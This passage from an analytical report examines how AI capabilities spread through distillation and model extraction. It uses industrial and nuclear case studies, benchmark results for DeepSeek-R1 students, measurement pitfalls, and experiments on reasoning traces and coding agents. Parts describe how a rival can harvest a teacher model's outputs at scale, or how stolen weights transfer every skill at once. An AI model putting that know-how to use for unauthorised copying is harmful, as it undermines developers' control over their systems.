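A maker can also lose the ability to copy its own product. A plant in Tennessee produced a classified material code-named Fogbank in the 1980s for the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, decided that it needed more. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report from the auditors who work for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities. The agency considered an easier substitute but rejected it, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

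In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. The overrun was $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant on standby.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes the technical fault, drawing on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal. The new team reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a modern facility, where it produced a purer material than the original. But the warhead needed one of the old impurities, so the team had to change the process to put it back. Apparently the records described the steps without identifying the impurity as essential. The capacitor case involved the same problem, but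 here the copier and the original maker were the same organisation.

The Fogbank case is weaker evidence about lost skill than it first appears, because GAO mainly blames poor management. The new facility opened about a year late, which almost exactly matches the programme's delay, and the NNSA used the pilot plant less than it had planned. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the report as showing that bad planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The $69 million therefore doesn't measure the value of the forgotten knowledge. The loss was also temporary. In answers the Center published, the NNSA said that it had solved all the production problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

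Good records might have prevented some of the trouble. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons, and its staff documented every process in detail. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), those records help the people who make the cores today. The laboratory has an interest in praising its own archive, but it also says some lessons can't be found in manuals and it relies on mentoring to pass them on.

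### Four questions to ask of any capability

In 1987 the economist Sidney Winter distinguished several reasons why some knowledge is harder to pass on, and Zander and Kogut later applied similar distinctions to manufacturing. Four questions drawn from their work help to judge how much of an AI capability a student model might learn from outputs. Neither work is about distillation, so applying them to AI is an inference, and experiments on student models are a better guide where their results conflict with it.

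A full program or proof written by a model shows much of the model's skill at the task, but almost nothing about the developer's skill at training models. A human copier can't use a visible feature without recognising its importance, as with the laser's transformer, but a student model can learn such a feature anyway if its examples contain it. If the developer hides the reasoning behind an answer, the student is more like the physicist with the circuit diagram.

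The difficulty of copying depends partly on whether the copier can check success without the original. The laser builders could switch the device on. The NNSA couldn't test a warhead in a nuclear explosion, and one reason the Navy preferred Fogbank to a substitute was that warheads containing it had been tested that way before nuclear testing ended. When a capability has an easy and reliable check, an AI developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers before training the student on the rest, and can then let the student improve by trial and error without the teacher. Without such a check, the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skill, and the developer may not be able to tell them apart.

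A frontier model's best results may depend on a larger system that includes a search engine, a private database, software for running the model's commands and enough compute to attempt each question many times. The outputs reflect all of this, but training a student model on them changes only the student's weights. If the teacher looked up a figure, the student may learn to state figures just as confidently without looking them up. A rival can buy or build some of the missing parts, such as a search tool, but first it has to know the teacher used them.

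The cost of copying depends partly on what the copier already has. In Collins's study, the number of visits a laboratory needed varied partly with its existing expertise, and the imitators in Mansfield's study had to pay for equipment and factories. Likewise, the K2 team's largest model had already completed its broad training before it learned from other laboratories' agents. A report that someone copied a skill for a few thousand dollars may therefore leave out nearly everything that made the copying possible, and a newcomer could have to pay far more.

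The table applies the questions to two tasks that an AI company might want a model to do. The answers are judgements, not measurements.

| Question | Repairing a program that comes with tests | Choosing which research project to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output show how it was made? | Largely, if the record includes each command and edit | Only in part, because the stated reasons may omit what decided the matter |
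| Can the copier check success alone? | Yes, by running the tests | Only after months or years, and never for the rejected projects |
| Does it depend on a larger system? | Somewhat, since the model needs the code and a place to run it | Heavily, since a good choice depends on the staff, the budget and earlier results |
| What must the copier already have? | A capable base model and many programs with tests | A capable base model and its own record of past projects |

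Given these answers, program repair should be much easier to copy than the second task. Copying the second task might still give the student something useful, such as a habit of asking about costs and likely failures. But the student could sound like a good research manager without making good choices, and a test of its style would not detect the difference.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

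A paper or a blueprint contains only the information its author thought to include. The laboratories Collins studied had to telephone or visit other laboratories when their lasers failed, and the British defence laboratory that helped most of them became less accessible as enquiries increased. An AI service can answer thousands of new questions a day. If a student model keeps failing at one type of problem, its developer can request a thousand more examples of that type from the teacher model, and can keep doing so until the provider notices or the developer runs out of money.

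The failure of written sources in the laser study is a poor argument that distillation will fail. The study found that people learned from contact with someone who could already do the job, and a model that solves a problem can already do that job. But it has no such practice in creating a model like itself, however well it explains published training methods.

The weights differ even more from the industrial cases, in which skill that nobody could put into words was also hard to copy. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Nobody can put a large model's abilities into words either, but a computer can copy its weights perfectly. Shevlane writes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, that "the best description of the model is the model itself". The thesis, which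 draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, argues that AI is an unusual science because its results include working machines that other people can download and put to new uses.

Shevlane is mainly concerned with models that researchers choose to publish, but we can fairly safely infer that someone who stole a closed model's weights would get all of its unstated skills at once, without an apprenticeship. The thief would need only suitable computers and software to use them. Tacit knowledge protects a developer only while it stays in the heads of the staff, because once training has put a skill into the weights, it can be copied with them as easily as any other file of that size.

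This also makes Mansfield's 65% a bad estimate for AI. Copying a model from its weights costs almost nothing compared with training the original. The cost of copying from outputs alone depends on the capability, how good the copy has to be and what the copier starts with. An industrial imitator also had to match a whole product well enough to sell it, whereas a distiller may want only one skill.

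Finally, AI has no equivalent of fissile material, which every nuclear bomb requires. Compute comes closest, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. But compute has many ordinary uses, developers can rent it by the hour, and the amount needed for a given result depends on the method. Distillation may reduce that amount, since the student model learns from finished examples instead of discovering every solution itself. A copier can also start with an open-weight model, for which someone else has already paid for the most expensive computation.

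Compute has been a bigger barrier to copying some models than others. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse, but Shevlane reports that an undergraduate reproduced it and that free compute was available for replication efforts. He writes of a "compute moat" for GPT-3, the much larger successor that OpenAI offered through an online platform. The comparison with fissile material therefore fits a rival that wants to train a new frontier model from scratch much better than one that wants to add a single skill to a good model it already has.

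## Deciding what counts as a copy and measuring it

A rival that uses a teacher model's outputs to add one skill to its own good model has copied something, but how much depends on what counts as a copy. The rival's model, the student, might give the same answers as the teacher, reach the same test scores, or do the same job for whoever uses it. A model can do any one of these without the others, so an assessor has to decide which one matters before looking at the results.

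### Same answers, same scores, same use

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy is right. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong. If *O*(*x*) is the original's answer to question *x*, *C*(*x*) is the copy's answer and *y* is the correct one, then

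accuracy = Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*]

fidelity = Pr[*C*(*x*) = *O*(*x*)]

Two models that each score 90% can disagree on as many as 20% of the questions, if they never fail on the same one.

In their experiments with image classifiers, making an accurate copy took few queries. One classifier read house numbers with 97.4% accuracy. A copier who had its training images without the labels, and asked it to label only 250 of them, got a copy with 95.8% accuracy. High fidelity, meaning close agreement with the original, was much harder to get. On pictures of clothing, even a copier with the original's exact training data and settings got a copy that agreed with the original on only 93.4% of ordinary test pictures. Agreement fell to 67% on pictures altered to fool a classifier and 60% on random noise. Repeating the original's random choices during training raised agreement on ordinary pictures only to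 93.7%.

Which of the two a copier needs depends on the motive. A thief who wants a working product doesn't need to reproduce the original's mistakes, but an attacker who uses the copy to find inputs that will also fool the original needs both to fail on the same inputs.

Fidelity, or how closely a student agrees with its teacher, is usually the wrong test for someone worried about a capability spreading, because a student can get better at a task while agreeing less with its teacher. In an experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), extra artificial training images made a student agree more with its teacher but classify new images less accurately. Agreement and accuracy rose together when the teacher was much better than the student, presumably because agreeing with a much better model mostly means being right. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge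 Distillation* (2025) found a similar split between agreement and accuracy in small language models, with strong students often departing from their teachers' outputs on complex reasoning tasks.

Fidelity is also hard to define when a model's answers to the same question vary. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems a year. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that single attempts succeeded 79.8% of the time, but that at least one of 64 attempts succeeded on 90% of the problems. R1 therefore solved some problems on one attempt and failed them on another, so even a perfect copy's answers would often differ from R1's.

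Whether a copy serves the same use as the original depends on who has it and what other resources they have. One of R1's students, with 7 billion weights, solved 55.5% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, far fewer than R1. When it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, it solved 83.3%, more than R1 managed in one attempt. Someone with time and computers to spare could therefore use this student in place of R1 for such problems. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, treats OpenAI's smaller "mini" models as distilled from the company's larger ones. It reports that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Most people chatting with GPT-5-mini would hardly notice the difference, but someone who relied on it for obscure facts probably would.

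### The share of the gap recovered

To measure how much of a skill reached the student, an assessor can compare the student's gain with the teacher's original lead:

share of the gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A share of 0% means that training on the teacher's outputs added nothing, and 100% means that the student caught up.

The R1 experiment is nearly two years old, but it is still a useful example for working through the formula because so many of its numbers are public. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, including its full reasoning traces, and gave them no reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text, not training on R1's word probabilities, as Epoch AI says in a footnote. The six models therefore learned only from what a customer could collect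 from a service that showed its full traces.

The table covers three students built on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number in each name is how many billions of weights the model has. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level. MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The scores before distillation come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) for the two larger models and from *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) for the smallest.

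| Student | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | R1 (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 0 to 30 (assumed) | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% to 91% |
| 32B | GPQA | 48.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 60% |
| 14B | GPQA | 32.8 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 68% |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 28.9 | 79.8 | 30% |
| 1.5B | GPQA | 16.4 | 33.8 | 71.5 | 32% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 58.5 | 83.9 | 97.3 | 65% |
| 1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 0.0 | 16.9 | 65.9 | 26% |

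The 32B model's AIME score before distillation is an assumption. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) shows that Alibaba's much larger specialist mathematics model solved 9 of the 30 problems, so the general 32B model probably did no better. The assumption has little effect on the result, because the student finished so close to R1 that any plausible starting score gives a share near 90%.

On GPQA the starting score matters much more. The 14B student finished with a lower score than the 32B student but recovered a larger share of the gap, because it started 15 points lower. The share measures what distillation added, so an assessor also needs the final score to judge how good the copy is.

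The 32% share for the 1.5B student on GPQA is very uncertain. The student's starting score of 16.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because the model often failed to produce a usable answer. Using 25% as the starting score lowers the share to 19%. The final score is also disputed. DeepSeek reports 33.8%, while Xu and colleagues list 15.9%, slightly below the starting score. The student therefore recovered about a third of the gap or none of it, depending on which final score is used. The 32B and 14B figures are also uncertain, though less so, because the tests may not match. Alibaba's team gave its models five worked examples and calls the test simply GPQA, whereas DeepSeek used the Diamond questions and generally followed a standard set of prompts. A share is only trustworthy if the same people tested the student before and after training, and the teacher,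 in the same way.

The formula also attributes all of the gain from training to the teacher. Some of that gain might have come from any good set of worked solutions, or from practice without a teacher. To find out how much, the developer needs to train a comparison model from the same starting point without the teacher's answers.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made such a comparison with the 32B model. It trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, instead of training it on R1's answers.

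| Training of the 32B base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's samples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

R1's samples clearly helped this base model more than this amount of reinforcement learning did. Using the reinforcement-learning scores as the formula's starting point measures how much the teacher added beyond the gains DeepSeek got without one. The share is then 78% on AIME and 43% on GPQA, lower than before but still large.

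The experiment tested only one recipe for reinforcement learning, and others may work better, so it doesn't prove that a model of this size needs a teacher. *AgentMath* (2025) compares later results. A different recipe, DAPO, took the same base model to 50.0% on AIME 2024, only a small improvement. Another system, rStar2-Agent, reached 69.4%, close to the distilled student. But it started from a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and it could use tools while solving the problems, so much of the improvement may not have come from better reinforcement learning.

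The 32B base model may also have been trained on other models' reasoning from the web before either experiment began. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on a 7B mathematics model released before o1, the OpenAI model that DeepSeek describes as the first reasoning model. The 7B model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned in the ordinary way. Reinforcement learning without a teacher model therefore produces some of the skill, though far less than the larger model gained from R1's samples.

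DeepSeek concluded that distillation was both economical and effective, but its comparison leaves out the roughly 147,000 hours of processor time used to train the teacher, R1, from its base model. A rival that can buy R1's answers can reasonably ignore that training because someone else has paid for it, but an estimate of the resources needed to create the capability should include it. The experiment also tested imitation and practice separately, although a copier can do both. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning to its students could improve them substantially.

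### Compute saved and lag

Developers and governments often care less about a student model's score than about the resources needed to build it and when it arrived. Compute saved is the processing power a developer would have needed to reach a given score without the teacher, divided by what it needed with the teacher. If a company would have needed ten units of compute without the teacher's outputs and needed two with them, it saved a factor of five.

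This measure puts different skills on one scale, and it suits questions about export controls and budgets. But analysts can't observe how much compute a student would have needed without distillation, so they estimate it from how scores rise with compute in other models. The result also depends heavily on the test. From the R1 students, Epoch AI estimates compute savings of several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH, and tentatively guesses several-fold across broad capabilities. Part of the difference between the two tests may be an artefact. When scores are already high, even a large increase in compute adds only a point or two, so a small gain from distillation looks like a very large saving.

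Dollar comparisons can also mislead. Xu and colleagues at the social media company Sina Weibo put the training cost of their VibeThinker-1.5B at $7,800, compared with $294,000 for R1. Neither figure includes pre-training, which Alibaba had already done for VibeThinker.

Lag is the time a follower takes to match a leading model's performance. It is the easiest of the three measures to calculate, since it needs only dates and scores. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 in January 2025. By May, *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) reported 85.3% for a model with 32 billion weights, a lag of about four months. In November, VibeThinker-1.5B reached 80.3% with 1.5 billion weights, so the lag for a model of that size was about ten months. The same method gives the lag between countries, or between open-weight models and the frontier, a gap Epoch AI finds roughly constant.

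A short lag doesn't show that the follower copied anything. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. If it is true, knowing that the method worked may have been enough for a laboratory with the right staff to build one, much as knowing that a bomb could work helped the Soviet physicists. Publication dates also distort the lag, because a developer may finish a model months before announcing it. The true lag is longer than the public one if the leader waited longer to announce, and shorter if the follower did.

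### How tests distort all three measures

All three measures depend on a test, and the tests in the R1 experiment have become less informative. By June 2026 the AIME could no longer distinguish between strong models. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model it is named after, which has 3 billion weights, with nine much larger ones on that year's problems. The nine scored between 89.8% and 95.8%, a range of less than two problems out of 30, and VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3%. Taken literally, these results put it ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's leading models, which scored 91.7%.

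When the best models all score close to 100%, the test understates the teacher's lead. This makes the share recovered look larger and the follower seem to have caught up sooner. A harder test fixes this. On OJBench, a more demanding programming test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.8% and VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6%.

A narrow choice of tests has a similar effect. VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1 on three mathematics competitions, by 8.7 points on one of them, but scored only 46.7% on GPQA, compared with R1's 71.5%. Its developers say they released it "not as a deployable solution" but as evidence of what small models can do. An assessor who looked only at the mathematics results would conclude that it could replace R1 with less than a four-hundredth of the weights. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to such uneven results because their developers optimise them for particular benchmarks.

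The last problem is that a model may have been trained on the test questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) checked for this by giving models the first part of a question and asking them to continue it. Given the first 80% of the text, the 32B Qwen base model completed 17 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 word for word, but only 2 of those from 2025. Given the first 40%, it completed 10 from 2024 and none from 2025. The model had almost certainly been trained on many of the 2024 problems, so that year's test is a poor one for its distilled version. DeepSeek says it filtered its own training data for overlaps with the tests, but admits its method could not catch paraphrased questions.

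It is harder to say how much this inflated the results. If the base model had memorized the solutions, it would have scored higher before distillation, making the share smaller, but if fine-tuning trained it to use what it had memorized, the share would be larger. Problems written after the base model's release help settle the question. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions for this reason, confirms that contamination affected earlier benchmarks.

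For the 1.5B student, the figures that Xu and colleagues collected give a share of 30% on the 2024 problems and 28% on the 2025 ones, so memory explains little of its gain. Memory may explain more of the 7B student's gain. *AgentMath* shows that student falling from 55.0% to 39.7% between the two years, while R1 fell only from 79.8% to 70.0%. DeepSeek's own test put R1 at 75% on the 2025 problems, which would make the student's fall look even worse by comparison. This is a warning sign rather than proof, because the 2025 problems may have been harder for small models. None of these reports gives a 2025 score for the 32B student, whose share of about 90% is the most impressive in the table and also the most exposed to doubts about memorization.

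### What newer results changed

In the R1 experiment, the smallest student absorbed about a third of R1's mathematical skill and scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. VibeThinker-1.5B started from the same base model and scored 80.3%, after its developers trained it on more varied solutions and then added reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's simple recipe, rather than the model's size, therefore limited the student's share. Any share calculated from one experiment is likewise best read as the least a copier could get, unless the test itself inflated it.

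Small models' scores on GPQA have risen more slowly. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7%, which its developers took as a sign that small models might be inherently limited in how much general knowledge they can hold. Seven months later, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, almost level with the January 2025 version of R1, and 72.9% when it made 32 attempts at each question and checked its own main claims. By then, the best large model in the comparison had reached 91.9%, about 22 points above the 70.2% score. An assessor therefore has to say which teacher, at which date, they are measuring the copy against.

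Outsiders also can't calculate the share of the gap for these newer models unless they know which model was the teacher. Xu and colleagues say that VibeThinker-3B learned from "strong teacher models", but their account of the training data doesn't name them. DeepSeek could report its experiment so fully because it owned the teacher and trained the students itself. In a dispute between companies, the accuser usually knows only its own model's scores, and the accused knows what it trained on. Everyone else has to rely on lag, the measure that provides the least information about copying.

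## Skills that copy well: mathematical reasoning and coding

DeepSeek trained its student models on R1's full reasoning traces as well as its answers, which probably explains much of their success in mathematics. A toy problem from machine learning theory shows how much the reasoning steps can matter.

### Learning from labels and learning from steps

The parity problem is to determine whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 contains three, so its label is "odd". One learner might see only the final label of each string, while another also sees whether the running total of ones is odd or even after each digit.

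| String | Final label | Running total after each digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1011 | odd | odd, odd, even, odd |
| 1001 | even | odd, odd, odd, even |

These strings differ only in the third digit, but their labels are opposite. The labels don't show which digit made the difference, since changing any other digit would also have flipped the label. The running totals diverge at the third digit. Each total also depends only on the previous total and the next digit, so the second learner can find the rule by solving a series of easy problems.

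With four digits, either learner could memorise all 16 strings. The published theorems cover a harder version, in which the strings are long, only some of the digits count, and the learner doesn't know which ones. If half the digits count, there are 6 possible rules for strings of four digits and about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for strings of 64. A learner that picks 31 of the 32 relevant digits correctly and gets one wrong will still be right only half the time on random strings.

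Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which uses the gradient of the error to repeatedly change the weights in the direction that most reduces it. In the parity problem, a nearly correct rule has the same error as a completely wrong one, so the gradient contains almost no information about the right rule. If *N* is the number of possible rules and *F* limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, the gradient's variance from one rule to another is at most *F*²/*N*. When *N* is extremely large, very small calculation errors are enough to hide this variation.

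*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that intermediate results remove this obstacle. The steps it uses are the parities of pairs of relevant digits, then of pairs of pairs, instead of a running total. When the training examples include these steps, a simple recurrent network can reach any desired accuracy, and the number of updates it needs grows polynomially with the string's length. Without the steps, its error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially. The paper also proved that any function computable in polynomial time can be learned with enough intermediate labels. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from the final labels alone.

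The negative result for parity applies to full gradient descent, which uses all the examples for every update. Wies and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time and can learn parity from a specially constructed starting point. A learner that can compare examples freely can also solve the problem quickly with ordinary algebra.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models. If the network receives the correct earlier steps at each point during training, it can learn any parity rule in a single update. Their negative result assumes small, worst-case errors in the gradient. They also set in advance the part of the network that turns a sum into a parity, so it had to learn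 only which positions to combine.

Their experiment used strings of 64 digits, up to 32 of which affected the answer. The network trained only on final labels never did better than guessing, while the one given the correct steps solved the problem. A third network was graded on every step but had to compute each one from its own earlier results. It got better at the steps, but its errors accumulated and its final answers stayed at chance. Wies and colleagues found the same contrast with a much larger, standard transformer. It easily learned the task on 32-digit strings when given the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

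Few practical tasks are like parity, where a nearly correct rule is useless, and a language model starts with far more knowledge than the networks in these theorems. The theorems show that intermediate steps can make an intractable problem easy, but only experiments on real student models can measure how often they do.

### A thousand worked examples

In early 2025 two groups showed that a capable model could improve greatly at competition mathematics after training on very few reasoning traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model already tuned to follow instructions, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose reasoning was visible to customers at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

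The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, closing 70% of the gap to Gemini's 60.0%. When the researchers made the student think for longer, it scored 56.7%, closing 90% of the gap, although they gave Gemini no such help. Both shares are rough, because a single answer would change either one by ten percentage points.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model on 817 examples and reports a rise from 16.5% to 57.1% on the same test. Its starting score is ten points lower than that of *s1*, probably because *LIMO* averaged 16 attempts at each problem while *s1* used one. *LIMO*'s example solutions came from human experts and several models, including R1, so the result shows how much a few good solutions can help, but not how much any one teacher contributed.

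The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the student on all 59,000 examples in their pool, it scored 53.3%, only one problem better than with their chosen 1,000. With a random 1,000 from the same pool, it scored 36.7%. Ye and colleagues also trained the student on 100,000 worked solutions of a more conventional kind, and its score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. They then compared solutions of different quality to the same 500 problems. Students trained on detailed solutions with frequent checks scored about 15 points higher on AIME than students trained on bare lists of steps.

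Training can work even when many of the traces are wrong. The automatic grader in the *s1* experiment judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for reasoning, and none of the methods tested for filtering out bad answers helped significantly. A student model can apparently learn how to work through problems from failed attempts too. Checking answers should matter more when the student practises by itself, because its reward then depends on the check.

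### A new skill or an existing one

It seems implausible that a model could learn competition mathematics from 1,000 examples, half of them wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning during pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Ye and colleagues propose much the same, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the *s1* model, treats the result as revealing an ability latent in the weights.

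The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and structure as the newer model, but its pre-training included a smaller amount of good material on mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and about 60% on the easier MATH-500, compared with 94.8%. The traces were therefore of little use to a model without the right background. The newer model also improved from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, after training only on mathematics. The examples can hardly have taught it the science, so they must have helped it use knowledge it already had. However, the *s1* student gained less than eight points on GPQA, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

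As with DeepSeek's students, this student may have memorised AIME 2024 problems. Ye and colleagues also tested it on a 2024 Chinese school competition, which they chose because it was recent. The student's score there rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

Other results suggest that larger training sets add something new. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 samples, scored at least 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than either small-data student. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever produce that result. The trend is clearer in the 7-billion-weight models that the OpenThoughts project trained on increasingly large datasets.

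| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| About 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

If the examples only activated a skill the model already had, the gains should have levelled off much sooner. The last model scored 15.3 points higher on AIME 2025 than DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. But the project also improved its choice of questions and used a different teacher for the last model, so not all of the rise came from adding examples.

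The two views are easier to reconcile if a skill has several parts. The newer Qwen model may have had most of the mathematical knowledge but lacked the habit of working at length, checking its work and trying another approach. A thousand traces could teach that habit, but teaching new techniques, or knowledge that a smaller model lacks, would take many more. Extra attempts did not make up for the missing habit. Muennighoff and colleagues let the original model try each problem up to 64 times and took its most common answer, but it still could not match their student.

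How much a rival could copy therefore depends as much on its base model as on the teacher's outputs. If a good open-weight model already has the underlying knowledge, a rival may need so few traces that a query limit would hardly slow it down. The same traces would do little for a model that lacks the knowledge. As open-weight base models improve, rivals will probably be able to copy more skills with few traces.

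### Which teachers work best

Guha and colleagues found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, than from the larger R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests. Students trained on QwQ-32B's outputs scored 2.6 points higher in mathematics and 1.9 points higher in programming. These differences are small compared with the total gains from distillation, but they mean that a copier may not need access to the strongest model to get most of the benefit.

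Earlier experiments suggested a more general problem, the "capacity gap", in which a weak student learns less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately good one. If the gap were large, frontier models would be poor teachers for small ones. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as showing that transfer doesn't rise steadily with the teacher's strength. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) tested how much the gap matters in practice.

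They began by repeating an earlier comparison of teachers on five mathematics tests, this time including the students' scores before training. Distillation had made the students worse in most cases, so the earlier work had mostly compared how much worse they became with each teacher. The students were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already tuned, and some were larger than one of their teachers. The students were also trained on the standard MATH problems, many of which are easy. Ye and colleagues found that replacing easy MATH problems with past AIME problems raised a student's AIME score by about 16 points, so question difficulty may partly explain why Ye and colleagues got much better results.

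Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. This time, distillation usually helped. The table counts only the tasks on which it helped consistently.

| Teachers compared | Tasks where distillation helped | Tasks with signs of a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
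| Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights and with 72 billion | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, which reasons briefly, and QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length | 10 | 2 |

The capacity gap is therefore real but inconsistent. On the two tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did as well or better at every size. Most of that advantage came from the better teacher solving more problems, which gave its students 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions. The advantage largely disappeared when both groups of students trained on the same problems. Most of these results come from single training runs and about 100 test questions per task, so the count of eight tasks in particular could easily change.

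This should not reassure a frontier developer much. Its model would usually be far ahead of a copier's student, and in that situation the stronger teacher did at least as well. Its model could also solve many problems that weaker teachers can't. The results also mean that a rival may have gained nothing from training on a frontier model's outputs, since a badly matched set of traces can leave the student worse than before.

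### Coding agents

A coding agent's record of searches, edits and tests includes intermediate steps even when the model's private reasoning is missing. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, studied whether a student model learns its teacher's way of working from such records. The student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen2.5 model that its developers fine-tuned on records of work by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Claude solved 50.7% of its tasks.

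Oderinwale compared how often each agent took each kind of action, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two agents with action frequencies *p* and *q*,

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − *H*(*p*)/2 − *H*(*q*)/2

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are. The result is 0 if the agents choose actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no actions in common. The divergence between Claude and its student was 0.25, about half the distance between other pairs of models. Both also had the same characteristic habit of creating a new file and immediately running a test. This sequence was 9.7 times as common in Claude's work as the baseline rate, and 6.0 times as common in the student's.

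The student was still one of the two easiest to recognise by behaviour among the study's ten agents, so it had not become a duplicate of its teacher. Shared habits are also weak evidence of shared skill, because a student can run tests at the same moments as its teacher but understand the results less well. Models released around the same time tended to behave alike, so a similar style doesn't prove that one learned from the other.

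*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence about skill because it separates the teacher's contribution from the student's own practice. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights on five kinds of long task. During some of its training attempts, the student could ask a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for advice in ordinary language, but the adviser never acted for it. The student then learned from the attempts that had succeeded with advice, as well as from rewards for completing tasks. It had no access to the adviser in the final test of 640 tasks, which meets this report's standard for a copied capability.

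The table compares it with a version of the same model that was trained on tasks with rewards but without an adviser. The scores are success rates, except on the visual design tasks, which have graded marks.

| Tasks | Before training | Practice alone | Practice and adviser | Teacher | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 77.3 | 85.2 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 66% |
| Coding | 27.3 | 32.0 | 36.7 | 78.1 | 19% |
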